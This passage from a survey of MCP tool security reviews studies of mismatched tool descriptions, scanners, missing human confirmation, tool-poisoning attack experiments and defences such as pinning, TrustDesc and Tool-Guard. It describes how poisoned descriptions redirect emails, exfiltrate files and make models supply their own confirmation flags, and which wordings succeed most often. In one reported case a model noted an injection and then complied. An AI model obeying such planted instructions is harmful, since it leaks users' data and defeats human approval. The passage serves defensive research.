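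$$(\Phi_{\text{claim}} \neq \Phi_{\text{act}}) \lor (\Psi_{\text{act}} \nsubseteq \Psi_{\text{claim}}).$$

A description is consistent if it matches the tool's function exactly and covers its side effects, even if it also warns of a side effect that never happens.

The researchers divide the problem into seven subtypes, illustrated here with the office assistant's `search_email`:

| Part of the definition | Subtype | Example |
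|---|---|---|
| Function | Undeclared | Also searches the shared drive |
| Function | Overclaimed | Promises to search attachments but reads only subject lines |
| Function | Misclaimed | Deletes the matching emails |
| Function | Ambiguous | Has the description "Process mail" |
| Side effect | Resource overconsumption | Rebuilds the index of the whole mailbox for every search |
| Side effect | State mutation | Marks every match as read |
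| Side effect | Data leakage | Uploads the search terms to an outside server |

Their program, DCIChecker, looks for these problems in Python servers without running any code:

1. It finds each tool in the source code and extracts its name, input schema and description.
2. It collects the function that implements the tool, the project's own helper functions up to three calls deep, and sensitive operations such as network requests.
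3. It asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether the description is consistent with this code, and separately whether it is inconsistent.
4. If the two answers differ, even if only about the subtype, a third prompt compares the reasons given for each and decides.

The model's accuracy depended heavily on how the question was worded. The researchers tested it on 400 real tools that they had checked by hand. When they asked only whether a tool's description was consistent, the model caught just 47% of the inconsistent tools. It caught all of them when asked only whether the description was inconsistent, but 21% of the tools it flagged were fine. The complete procedure caught 97.5% of the inconsistent tools (its recall), and 96.0% of the tools it flagged were inconsistent (its precision).

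The recall figure is too high for the ecosystem as a whole. The researchers drew half of the 400 tools from those DCIChecker had flagged and half from those it had passed, although it passes about eight times as many as it flags. Among the 200 passed tools, they found five inconsistent ones (2.5%). At that rate, DCIChecker would have missed about 380 cases among all 15,123 passed tools. Given about 1,830 correct detections, its recall would be roughly 83%. This estimate is uncertain because it depends on only five cases.

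In the full survey, DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of 19,200 tools (9.93%) as inconsistent. Excluding the 2,170 tools that had no valid description to compare, the share was 11.20%. Of the 2,214 servers, 775 (35%) had at least one inconsistent tool. Overclaimed functionality was the most common subtype, at 35.4% of cases, and undeclared side effects of all kinds made up 24.8%.

One of the real tools has the description "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR" (OCR turns images of text into text), but its code uploads the PDF to an external service. In the notation above, Ψ_act includes an upload and Ψ_claim doesn't, so the tool is inconsistent. Suppose a customer attaches a scanned contract to ticket 4812 and the worker asks the assistant to summarise it. The assistant calls the tool with the correct file and gets correct text back, but the contract has left the company. The upload wouldn't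 appear in a log of calls and results, which would show an ordinary conversion.

Shi and colleagues also count this as overclaimed functionality because they read the description as promising local conversion. That reading is debatable, since "local" could describe only where the file is stored. The undisclosed upload is a problem either way.

### Error, malice and harm

The formal definition does not depend on intent, so the 9.93% is not a count of attacks. Some cases look like mistakes, such as a tool that is described as providing weather forecasts but whose code looks up exchange rates. Other cases are harder to judge. According to its description, one trading tool requires the user to approve each order, but its code submits orders directly. The developer may have planned the approval step and never written it, or may have included the claim to reassure people. Another tool, described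 as an echo, adds a secret key from the server's environment to its reply. This could be deliberate, but it could also be leftover test code, since the key goes back to the agent and not straight to an attacker.

The inconsistencies seem to come more from bad habits than from a wave of attacks, although any particular server could still be malicious. Servers with at least three inconsistent tools made up 8.27% of all servers but accounted for 60.3% of the inconsistencies, and the problems on one server tended to be of the same subtype. Shi and colleagues suggest that shared templates and documentation styles explain this. The most common problem, a missing feature, is also less useful to an attacker than a hidden upload.

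A hostile description can also be consistent with the tool's code. For example, the poisoned adding tool from Invariant Labs could add two numbers as described. The next section covers experiments with such descriptions.

Surveys can't show how often false labels lead to harm. A false label does harm only if someone installs the server, a model calls the tool, and the false part matters for that call. Shi and colleagues counted tools, not calls. A wrong description on a popular server could mislead agents thousands of times a day, but one on an unused server does no damage, and 150 of the 400 servers in Afsar's survey couldn't even start. Estimating harm would require records of real calls, matched to the code that was running at the time.

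### Can scanners find the bad servers?

A company could scan servers for security problems before it installs them. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on 64,611 distinct servers, more than half of which they got running. Existing scanners flagged 96.89% of servers as risky, which would be little help in choosing a server even if every alert were correct. When the researchers checked a sample of alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. Different scanners also gave inconsistent results.

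Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, compared several scanners on the same 100 servers. They counted a report as confirmed only if they could reproduce the reported effect in an isolated machine:

| Scanner | Reports | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, a general code scanner | 141 | 27 | 19.2% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 191 | 70 | 36.6% |
| Cisco's mcp-scanner | 2 | 0 | 0% |
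| A language model reading the code unaided | 126 | 64 | 50.8% |
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 82.7% |

SCAN-MCP, the researchers' own program, has by far the best precision, but it missed 43 of the 70 flaws that they confirmed from AI-Infra-Guard's reports. A company that relied on it alone would have fewer false alarms but would leave known kinds of flaws in place.

Zha and colleagues ran Cisco's scanner in a mode that, much like DCIChecker, checks whether each tool's code matches its description. It made two reports, and both were wrong. If Shi and colleagues are right that about a third of servers have an inconsistent tool, the scanner probably missed many, although the two samples differ and Shi and colleagues' definition of inconsistency is broad.

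Scanners also miss deliberate attacks. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of 12 types of attack. Invariant Labs' mcp-scan detected four of them, all with poisoned descriptions.

Anyone who runs several scanners together has to decide what to do when they disagree. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared three scanners on a registry of agent skills, which are packaged instructions and code that extend an agent. Of the 35,600 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner and 1.3% had flags from all three. Requiring all three flags would therefore block about 460 skills, compared with 35,600 if any single flag were enough. The scanners disagree systematically because they look for different things. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that the registry judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 6.8%.

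Scanners do better on narrow questions. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports a manual check of one scanner's alerts for dependencies without a fixed version, in which 39 of 42 were correct. Those alerts concern a fact about the code, however, while deciding whether a tool does more than a user would expect requires judgement.

### Confirmation before destructive calls

If nobody can reliably tell which servers are safe, it matters more whether a person gets to approve a dangerous call. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether servers and hosts let a person do this. The paper calls a tool destructive if it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. This definition is broader than MCP's `destructiveHint` and includes `send_message`.

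A server can ask the user a question through the host, which MCP calls elicitation, but only if the host supports it. The researchers sorted destructive tools into five tiers by what the server does before the action:

| Tier | What the server does | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Neither asks for confirmation nor marks the tool as destructive | 70% |
| T1 | Marks the tool as destructive but never asks | 20% |
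| T2 | Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself, such as `confirm=true` | 8.9% |
| T3 | Asks the user, but goes ahead if the host can't relay the question | 0.2% |
| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

The estimates come from the source code of 1,000 repositories in the official registry, of which 200 had the most stars and 800 were drawn at random from the rest. A simple program picked out tools that looked destructive, and two language models from different companies read the code of 366 of them. Two people checked 60 tools and agreed with the models' tier on 58. The weak point was the program, which missed 83% of the destructive tools in 40 repositories that the researchers examined in full. After the researchers corrected for this, the combined share of T0 and T1 is fairly certain at 90% (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%), but T0 alone could be anywhere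 from 43% to 88%.

T2 doesn't count as human approval, because a model that follows an injected instruction can also fill in the confirmation argument. Yao and colleagues tested this with five low-cost models and a note-keeping server, where a list of notes contained an instruction to delete an extra note. When the injected text didn't mention the confirmation argument, the models tried the extra deletion 169 times. In 127 of those attempts, they set the argument to true themselves and the deletion went through.

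The researchers then read the code of 41 popular open-source hosts, made up of 25 applications and 16 software kits for building agents. By default, 32 of them (16 applications and all 16 kits) run an ordinary MCP tool call without any approval step. Seven hosts, including the code editors VS Code and Zed, ask the user. Cline, whose approval dialog came up earlier in connection with long arguments, is one of the 32, so its users may never see that dialog unless they change the settings.

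These results also show how little annotations matter at present. Only one host, OpenAI's Codex CLI, uses the destructive hint to decide whether to ask. In 39 of the others, the hint changed nothing, and in the last one, Qwen Code, a language model makes the decision. (VS Code does skip the question for tools marked read-only.)

Yao and colleagues paired each sampled destructive tool with each of the 25 applications. In 60.7% of pairs, the call would run without enforced approval. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers this to 47.5%. Every application counts equally in both figures, so they don't measure the share of users or calls at risk.

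The same pairs show what different changes would achieve:

| Change | Destructive calls that run unapproved | Destructive calls refused | Harmless calls that prompt the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays the server's questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless an annotation marks the tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without an answer | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

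The harmless calls in the last column are to tools the first program had flagged as possibly destructive, so the rate for all harmless tools may differ.

Asking by default works because the host then asks the user before calling a tool that has no annotations. The remaining 5.4% are tools annotated as read-only or non-destructive. Some of those labels are false, but `send_message` could accurately set `destructiveHint: false`. A host could catch more of these calls by skipping the question only for tools labelled read-only, but users would then see even more prompts. The study counts only whether a host asks, and a worker who sees dozens of these questions a day may stop reading them.

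## Attack experiments with hostile tool descriptions

A poisoned description does no harm until a model acts on it. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement of how often models do. They took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and wrote 1,348 test cases. Each case pairs an ordinary user request with one extra tool whose description contains hostile instructions. They put all the tool definitions in the model's context, sent the request and recorded the calls the model proposed.

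They tested 20 agents, made up of 16 models, four of which they ran with reasoning both on and off. On average, 36.5% of the attacks succeeded. The highest rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. The attacks came in three types, shown here with the office assistant:

| What the hostile description does | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Changes an argument of another tool | The worker asks to email a colleague, and the message goes to the attacker | 46.7% |
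| Diverts a request for the poisoned tool itself | The worker asks for the time, and the assistant opens a private file | 36.7% |
| Adds a step before another tool | The worker asks to save a file, and the assistant first opens a private one | 26.7% |

Models rarely refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3%. Most unsuccessful attacks failed because the model ignored the instructions.

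Hostile text that works in a tool result may not work in a tool description. MCPTox tested this by moving such text from InjecAgent, an older benchmark, into tool descriptions. The text's success rate against the model Qwen3-8B was 0.1%, compared with 41.8% for MCPTox's own cases. The paper suggests that models can easily ignore a command in a long list of definitions unless it also specifies when to act.

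The paper's figures only partly support its conclusion that more capable models are often easier to attack. Turning reasoning on raised the attack success rate for all four sizes of Qwen3. With reasoning on, however, the rates from the smallest model to the largest were 41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6%, so they did not rise steadily with size.

### Intended calls and real ones

MCPTox measures only which tool call the model writes, not whether the call succeeds. In a real system, the host might reject the call or the tool might fail, and stolen data would still have to leave the machine. Counting intended calls can therefore overstate the harm.

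MCPTox's attack success rate can also understate the risk. The paper counts an attack as failed if the agent calls the poisoned tool itself, on the grounds that this isn't stealthy, but such a call would probably still serve an attacker who wrote the tool's code. These calls made up 18.9% of the failures. If that share held for every agent, counting them as successes would raise the average success rate from 36.5% to about 48.5%.

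Even when an experiment runs the calls, somebody has to decide which ones count as attacks. Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, audited their own tool-poisoning experiment and found that when an agent used two tools exactly as the user had authorised, their grading program could count this as a successful attack if the description was poisoned and as harmless if it was clean. Corrected grading reclassified 58 supposed attacks or attempts as harmless completions, leaving three real transfers of protected data and one unauthorised forwarding. The 10,200 runs also amounted to only 180 distinct requests, because the models always gave the same output for the same input.

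Shaikh and Montaruli ran the calls and set up an independent server to collect anything that leaked. They tested 12 configurations, which they call frameworks. Eleven are code libraries for building agents, and the twelfth is OpenAI's plain programming interface, with no library in between. They combined these with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, which makes 9,720 runs. Each run went as follows:

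1. The agent connected to a legitimate server, with tools for files and web requests, and to a malicious server with poisoned definitions.
2. The agent received a harmless request from the user. A file containing a secret marker lay in its workspace.
3. The framework ran whatever calls the model made.
4. A program searched the calls for the collecting server's address, the secret or access to the planted file, and checked the collecting server's own log.

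Excluding errors and combinations that a framework did not support, 9,215 runs had a result. The attack succeeded in 2,113 of them, or 22.9%. The evidence for these successes varied in strength:

| Strongest evidence | Runs | Share of successes | Share of all scored runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The collecting server received the secret | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| The collecting server received a request without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
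| The agent made a matching call, but nothing arrived | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |

The last row looks like the weakest evidence mostly because of how the test was designed. In 1,067 of those runs, the agent put the collecting server's address in a call to one of the malicious server's own tools, which only recorded the call and returned a dummy answer. A real attacker's tool would already have received whatever the agent put in the arguments. The other main group, 290 runs in which the agent only read the planted file, is less convincing because nothing left the machine and the researchers ran no trials without poisoning to show how often an agent would open the file anyway.

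A second run of the whole experiment gave nearly the same overall rate, and the researchers checked 1,259 transcripts by hand.

### Differences between models

Success rates varied far more between models than between frameworks:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
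| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 34.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

In these figures, better models were not consistently easier to attack. Anthropic's newer models resisted attacks much better than its older ones, while Mistral Large 3 did worse than both its predecessor and the much smaller Ministral.

A low rate can also mean that a model struggled to use its tools, rather than that it resisted the attack. DeepSeek-R1 followed 70.9% of the attacks in MCPTox but only 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's newer study. The two studies used different attacks and definitions of success, but the model may also have struggled to call tools at all in the newer set-up. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often each model completed its ordinary task, so the results don't show whether this happened. This explanation is much less likely for Claude Opus 4.8,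 which explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description.

Fable 5's figure of two successful attacks in 465 scored runs excludes runs in which Anthropic's content filter stopped the request before the model produced any output. Counting all errors as successful attacks would raise the rate to 13.5%. That would greatly overstate the model's vulnerability, since a request that produces no output can't leak a file, but the blocked runs do mean that the filter provided some of the protection.

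Attacks against Sonnet 5 succeeded in ten runs. In four of them, the model identified the prompt injection in its output and then made the attacker's tool call anyway. Four cases are too few to estimate how common this is, but they show that a host can't treat a written warning from the model as a refusal.

### Do frameworks add any protection?

Nine of the twelve configurations, including the plain OpenAI interface, had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Shaikh and Montaruli read the code and found that none of the frameworks checked tool descriptions before passing them to the model. Two frameworks still had lower rates because of features built for other purposes.

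The attack succeeded in 16.6% of runs on Pydantic AI, which refuses to load two tools with the same name. In 14 of the 45 scenarios, the malicious server reused a legitimate tool's name, so the framework stopped 250 runs before the model received any input. Without those runs, the attack succeeded in 123 out of 492, or 25.0%, which is similar to the rates for the other frameworks.

AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, and the collecting server never received a request from it. Its models still generated the attacker's calls, but AG2's tool-running component rarely completed outgoing calls. The researchers warn against choosing AG2 for security on this basis, because the calls would go through if the tools were connected differently. If legitimate messages fail in the same way, the fault that protects the office assistant would also stop it from answering customers.

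Attacks were more successful against the smolagents framework, at 34.4%. Smolagents presents tools to the model as Python code, and the researchers think this bypasses training that taught models to be wary of instructions in ordinary tool definitions.

There are reasons to be cautious about the finding that the other nine frameworks are alike. For five frameworks, including LangChain, the researchers' own connecting code kept the malicious tool whenever two tool names clashed, because the framework would otherwise have failed or dropped one of the two. In normal use, some of those frameworks might have had accidental protection like Pydantic AI's. The researchers also set aside the three unusual frameworks before testing whether the other nine differed. Although the nine had similar averages, they differed for particular models, and the rate for Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 percentage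 points across them.

Other evidence is mixed on how much the code around the model matters. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) cites a separate study in which that code explained only 0.5% of the variance in results. But *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) found large differences among seven finished applications, including strong guardrails in Claude Desktop and high susceptibility in Cursor. Finished applications can add warnings, injection detection and other protections that a bare library leaves to its users, so developers who build on one of the nine frameworks should expect to supply those protections separately.

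### Which hostile texts worked

The success rates for different attack classes look informative at first:

| Class | Scored runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter binding, which targets a tool's arguments | 208 | 51.9% |
| Instructions in the tool description | 5,359 | 27.2% |
| Instructions hidden in annotations | 206 | 24.3% |
| Claims of special authority in the protocol | 210 | 3.3% |
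| Unicode encoding | 209 | 0.0% |

But each scenario could run at most 216 times, once for each combination of framework and model. Every class in this table except instructions in the description therefore appears to depend on a single scenario. The 24.3% for annotations is the success rate of one hostile text, and a different text could succeed much more or less often.

That one text is still enough to show that annotations can carry an attack. The four true-or-false labels have no room for a sentence, but annotations can also include a display title. An instruction in the title would be missed if the host scans only the description or shows the user nothing else.

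Even within the description field, wording made a large difference to how often attacks succeeded. Instructions in Chinese or German that presented the leak as a compliance requirement succeeded in 66.0% of runs. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), which tested tools offered to agents in a web browser, found similar variation between texts. A misleading description worked on three recent models in 38% to 78% of attempts in one scenario, but never worked on any of them in another.

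Fixed scenarios are therefore a weak basis for predicting what a determined attacker could achieve. Shaikh and Montaruli took theirs from published techniques and used the same texts on every model. The newest models may have been trained on similar attacks, which could partly explain their low rates.

The study also measured only one kind of harm, data leaks. A description that made the assistant delete the support archive or give a customer wrong information would not have counted. Each run included only one user request, so the study did not test attacks that build up over a longer conversation.

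### A simple text scanner

Shaikh and Montaruli also built a scanner that checks descriptions when a server connects. It looks for instruction-like wording, encoded text and descriptions longer than 500 characters.

The scanner flagged 20 of the 45 scenarios. It also flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions from public servers, a false-positive rate of 7.2%. The check for instruction-like wording caught every attack the scanner found, and the other two checks added only false alarms. Six of the nine false alarms were descriptions that contained sensible instructions to use another tool from the same server instead.

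A false alarm at this stage creates less work than one during a task, because somebody has to review a description only when it is new or has changed. The missed attacks are the bigger problem. Some had the hostile text in tool results, which this scanner doesn't check. Others used text worded as a policy, invisible characters or another language, like the Chinese and German texts that had worked so often. An attacker who knows the scanner's rules can choose one of these methods, so even the 44% detection rate is probably optimistic.

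### Many attempts

Claude Opus 4.8 followed the attack in eight of 530 runs, or about 1.5%. That sounds safe, but the office assistant loads its tool definitions again in every session, so a malicious server gets another chance each time at no extra cost. The chance of at least one success grows with repetition in the same way as the chance of at least one false alarm in a long task. For K independent attempts with the same probability p, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give it as 1 − (1 − p)^K. For 50 attempts at 1.5%, this is

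$$1-0.985^{50} \approx 0.53.$$

An attack that fails 98.5% of the time would thus succeed at least once in 50 attempts with a probability of about 53%.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Suppose instead that 1.5% of hostile texts always fool the model and the rest never do. The average success rate is still 1.5%, but an attacker who loads the same text in 50 sessions has only a 1.5% chance of ever succeeding. With 50 unrelated texts, the chance would again be 53%.

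Repeating the whole experiment suggests that the truth lies between these extremes. The two runs gave the same result for 93.5% of combinations, but they would have agreed on only about 65% if every combination had had the same 22.9% chance. The outcome therefore depends more on the particular text, model and framework than on luck.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows the same pattern for prompt injection in coding tasks. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and 0.3% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning on succeeded. If attempts were independent, about 18 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only seven did. By contrast, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found that attempts were close to independent on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. It estimated a 99.6% chance of at least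 one success within ten attempts, or 93.6% if the attacker resent the same prompt each time.

An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula suggests. When Anthropic ran a stronger version of the automated attacker on the same 40 scenarios, the attacker's success rate against Sonnet 5 rose from 0.3% to 19.47%, and it succeeded at least once in 36 of them. It had trained on the scenarios used in the test, which real attackers usually can't do. Even so, the 1.5% for Opus 4.8 comes from one set of texts and could change considerably with another.

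A worker who sees the assistant refuse and quote a hostile description may remove the server long before the fiftieth session, which would end its attacks.

### Five rejected reports

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations before publication, and all five were rejected. The vendors' reasons differed:

| Recipient | Subject | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| MCP software kit | Rug pulls | The protection is "host-side review of tool calls" |
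| LangChain | Checking the data that servers supply | The library is "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation" |
| LangChain | Skipped checks on tool inputs | The behaviour is "functioning as intended" |
| Microsoft, for AutoGen | Changed input schemas | The attacker "must already control the MCP server", which the documentation treats as trusted |
| deepset, for Haystack | Tool poisoning | This is "trusted configuration behavior rather than a framework vulnerability" |

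(AutoGen is a separate project from AG2, the framework in the experiment.) deepset did agree to make the implications clearer in its documentation.

Shaikh and Montaruli reply that the vendors assume a trust boundary that doesn't exist when people install servers from public registries. They also argue that responsibility shifts from layer to layer until only the model is left, and that no model provider contractually guarantees resistance to injection.

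The vendors' position is reasonable when it comes to judging the content of descriptions, because a library can't know which instructions a developer wants its agent to follow. Even the researchers' own scanner missed more than half of the scenarios. The vendors' position is weaker for rug pulls that rewrite a description. Pinning descriptions, as Invariant Labs recommended, doesn't require judging what the text means, and a framework could pin them for every application built on it.

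Reliable review by the host would be a good alternative, but most of the hosts that Yao and colleagues examined run ordinary tool calls without asking the user. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Li and Gao (2025) tested Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline, and found that these hosts ran the model's chosen call without independently verifying the tool or its arguments. The hosts would even try to call a tool that no longer existed if its name was still in the conversation history.

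## Defence experiments on tool definitions

Shaikh and Montaruli's text scanner is easy to evade because an attacker can word an instruction in many ways. Several other defences don't depend on recognising hostile wording in a definition. They prevent the definition from changing, rewrite it, limit or trace its influence, or give the host separate knowledge of what each action requires.

### Pinning and signing

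A client that pins a tool compares checksums, also called hashes (H). If D₀ is the definition the worker approved and D is the one the server sends today, the client accepts D only if

$$H(D) = H(D_0).$$

A signature adds evidence of who wrote the definition. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose an extension to MCP in which the publisher signs the name, description, schema, version number and required permissions together. The client then works as follows:

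1. It checks the signature against the publisher's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails.
2. It asks the user to approve any tool or version it has not seen before.
3. If the version number is unchanged, it compares hashes and asks again if they differ.
4. It stores the approved version, hash and permissions.

Suppose the owner of `send_message` adds a line to its description, after approval, saying that every message must also go to an outside address. The hash no longer matches, so the client asks the worker to approve the new text before the model reads it. But if the line was there from the start, the worker has already approved it and the hash will match every time. The signature will also be valid, because the attacker signed the description with that line in it.

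ETDI prevents a stranger from passing off a tool as the work of a known publisher. Bhatt and colleagues call this impersonation "tool poisoning", so their claim to counter tool poisoning doesn't cover a publisher who signs hostile instructions.

ETDI can also miss a rug pull that changes only a tool's server code, as in the ETDI paper's own example. A "Daily Wallpaper" tool is approved as version 1.0. Weeks later, its server code starts searching the user's documents for financial keywords and uploading the matches, still under the label 1.0. ETDI can include a hash of the tool's API contract, which lists the requests it accepts and the replies it returns, but the new code can leave that contract unchanged, so the client would see the same definition and version.

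Signing the code as well would help with servers that run on the user's own computer. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) describes releases in which one signature covers the manifest, code and dependencies. Nobody can then alter the package unnoticed, but the publisher can still sign a new release with a hidden routine in it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, lists several forms of rug pull, and what each hash would notice follows from what it covers:

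| Change after approval | Hash of the definition | Hash of the whole local package |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned description | Noticed | Noticed |
| Back door behind the same interface | Missed | Noticed |
| Compromised dependency | Missed | Noticed if the hash covers dependencies |
| Remote address redirected to an attacker | Missed | Missed, because the code runs elsewhere |

Honest updates trigger the same alarm as hostile ones, and an attacker who makes many small changes may get each of them approved.

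Bhatt and colleagues built a prototype but measured neither attack success nor task success. These missing measurements matter little for detecting changed descriptions, since comparing two hashes doesn't depend on a model's judgement. They matter more for the approval prompt, because the defence fails if users approve without reading it. According to *MCP-38*, current clients don't alert users to changed definitions, although Rostamzadeh and colleagues report that the scanner mcp-scan can enforce pinning.

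### Writing the description from the code

A pinned description can still be false. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discards the publisher's description and generates a new one from the source code. This is meant to remove hostile instructions as well as boasts such as "highest quality", which can lead the model to call an attacker's tool without instructing it to.

TrustDesc has three stages:

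1. A program finds the function behind the tool and everything that function can call. A language model then cuts branches that this particular tool can never reach.
2. The program deletes comments, shortens function and variable names to 20 characters and filters out promotional words. A model writes a summary, a list of functions and an input schema from what is left.
3. An agent tests the claims by using the tool, and the program removes or corrects those that fail.

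The first stage removes unused code, which can mislead even a good model. For example, one spreadsheet tool calls a shared helper function that can draw grid lines, but never passes the setting that turns them on. When the unused code was left in, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly described the tool as supporting custom chart styles. The third stage caught a false claim that another tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula. The test call failed, so the final description says that users must supply the sign.

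Ye and colleagues tested 52 tools from 12 servers on 208 tasks. The agent completed 84.1% of the tasks with the original descriptions and 87.7% on average with the new ones. The comparison slightly favours the new descriptions because the researchers derived half the tasks from them. But at most two tasks worked only with the original descriptions, so replacing them did little harm. With Gemini 3 Flash, generating a description took 26 seconds and cost 1.3 cents.

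The evidence on security is weaker. The researchers checked whether the hostile wording from seven published poisoning attacks reappeared in the generated descriptions. It never did, but this was almost guaranteed because TrustDesc deletes comments and embedded documentation before the model writes anything. They did not measure how often an agent carried out an attack.

The researchers also tested an adaptive attack through the remaining channel, the names in the code. Gemini 3 Flash acted as the attacker and renamed functions and variables in 12 tools over 15 rounds. The agent then chose between each original tool and its renamed copy. Both did the same job, so a 50% share for the copies would mean the new names had no effect. The copies' share ranged from 44.7% to 67.4%, with no upward trend, and the researchers conclude that TrustDesc is resilient. But even without an upward trend, an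 attacker can publish the best version found so far. At 67.4%, the agent picked the copy about twice as often as the original, though chance may explain part of that, as it is the highest of 15 results.

TrustDesc also needs source code, so it can't be used with most remote servers, and it assumes that the code isn't openly malicious. If `send_message` secretly copies messages to its developer, a faithful description might reveal this, but the study leaves such tools to malware scanners.

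### Do clearer descriptions improve security?

TrustDesc changes both who writes a description and how much information it contains. In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried only to make descriptions more useful. They trained a small model to rewrite a tool's description from the existing text and input schema, adding details such as valid formats and when not to use the tool. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the share of multi-step requests completed rose from 33.5% to 44.6% on one benchmark and from 49.5% to 74.9% on tasks involving a film database.

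These are large gains in reliability, but the experiments included no attacks. The rewriting model also reads the original description, so a hostile instruction could remain after the rewrite. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their model may invent constraints, such as a range of values that the server does not enforce. An agent might then rely on a check that doesn't exist.

TrustDesc provides some direct evidence that the information in a tool's description can affect security. One spreadsheet tool blocks certain unsafe formulas, but its original description doesn't mention this. The agent tried such a formula, got an error, and then wrote the same formula with a general-purpose tool that didn't check for it. When the description included the restriction, the agent refused before making any call. This is a single case, and the general-purpose tool would still accept the formula if an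 agent tried it.

A broader test gave the agent a choice between a tool and a worse copy of it, both with descriptions from TrustDesc:

| What the worse copy lacked | How often the agent chose it |
|---|---|
| Security checks | 41.6% |
| One feature | 18.8% |
| Two features | about 14% |

The agent avoided copies with missing features but only slightly preferred tools with security checks. There is therefore good evidence that clearer descriptions help agents complete tasks, but their tested benefit for security is small. TrustDesc removes hostile text mainly because the attacker no longer writes the description, and making an attacker's description clearer would not make it trustworthy.

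### Keeping a description away from other tools

A host without a tool's source code can still limit what a poisoned description can affect. In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built Tool-Guard to stop one tool's description from influencing calls to another.

Suppose a calendar add-on's description tells the assistant to email account details to an outside address before doing anything else. The worker asks only for a summary of ticket 4812, and the model proposes `send_message`. Tool-Guard handles this in four steps:

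1. A language model checks whether the call fits the worker's request and the calls so far. A second check asks whether the arguments come from the request or from earlier results. Neither check reads the tool descriptions.
2. If the call fails either check, Tool-Guard blocks it and moves `send_message` to a separate list.
3. The planning model chooses the next step twice, once seeing only the tools on that list and once seeing only the others. The poisoned text and `send_message` are now never in view together.
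4. Tool-Guard picks one of the resulting proposals, checks it and runs it if it passes.

The assistant can still use `send_message` later for a legitimate reply.

The researchers tested this on AgentDojo by adding hostile instructions to about 40% of the tools, mostly ones that agents rarely use. Each instruction told the agent to call a sensitive tool first, for example to send money to the attacker. Over five runs with Tool-Guard, the average attack success rate was 0.8% for GPT-4o mini, 1.5% for GPT-4o and 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

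Removing parts of the defence shows what each of them does:

| Version | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Tool-Guard | 72.2% | 58.8% | 2.1% |
| Checks only | 55.7% | 26.8% | 2.1% |
| Checks, with suspect tools hidden from the planner | 62.9% | 41.2% | 3.1% |

The checks provide nearly all the security, and the separate lists recover usefulness, much as hiding text in variables does for FIDES. The benchmark has 97 tasks, so the difference between 2.1% and 3.1% is one successful attack.

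Tool-Guard has the most thorough adaptive tests of the five defences. In one, the poisoned description claimed that the malicious step was "fully aligned" with the user's task. In others, an automated attacker repeatedly revised the description. One of the five adaptive attacks succeeded in 2.1% of the 97 tasks, and the other four never succeeded. However, these tests used GPT-4o mini, which followed the ordinary attack only 10.3% of the time even without a defence. Zero successes in 97 tasks is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence.

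The defence used about 45% more tokens when there was no attack, and tasks took 3.7 times as long on average. A typical travel task went from 12 to 40 seconds.

The second check also has a gap because it accepts any value that appeared in an earlier tool result. If ticket 4812 contains the attacker's address, the address counts as having a known source once the assistant has read the email. Only the first check could then catch the attack. The experiment placed its hostile text in tool descriptions, so it doesn't show how well Tool-Guard would handle this case.

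### Tracing a call through attention

Tool-Guard checks whether a call makes sense, but doesn't identify what caused it. *MINDGUARD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MindGuard, which looks for the cause in the model's attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier piece of text as it writes the next one.

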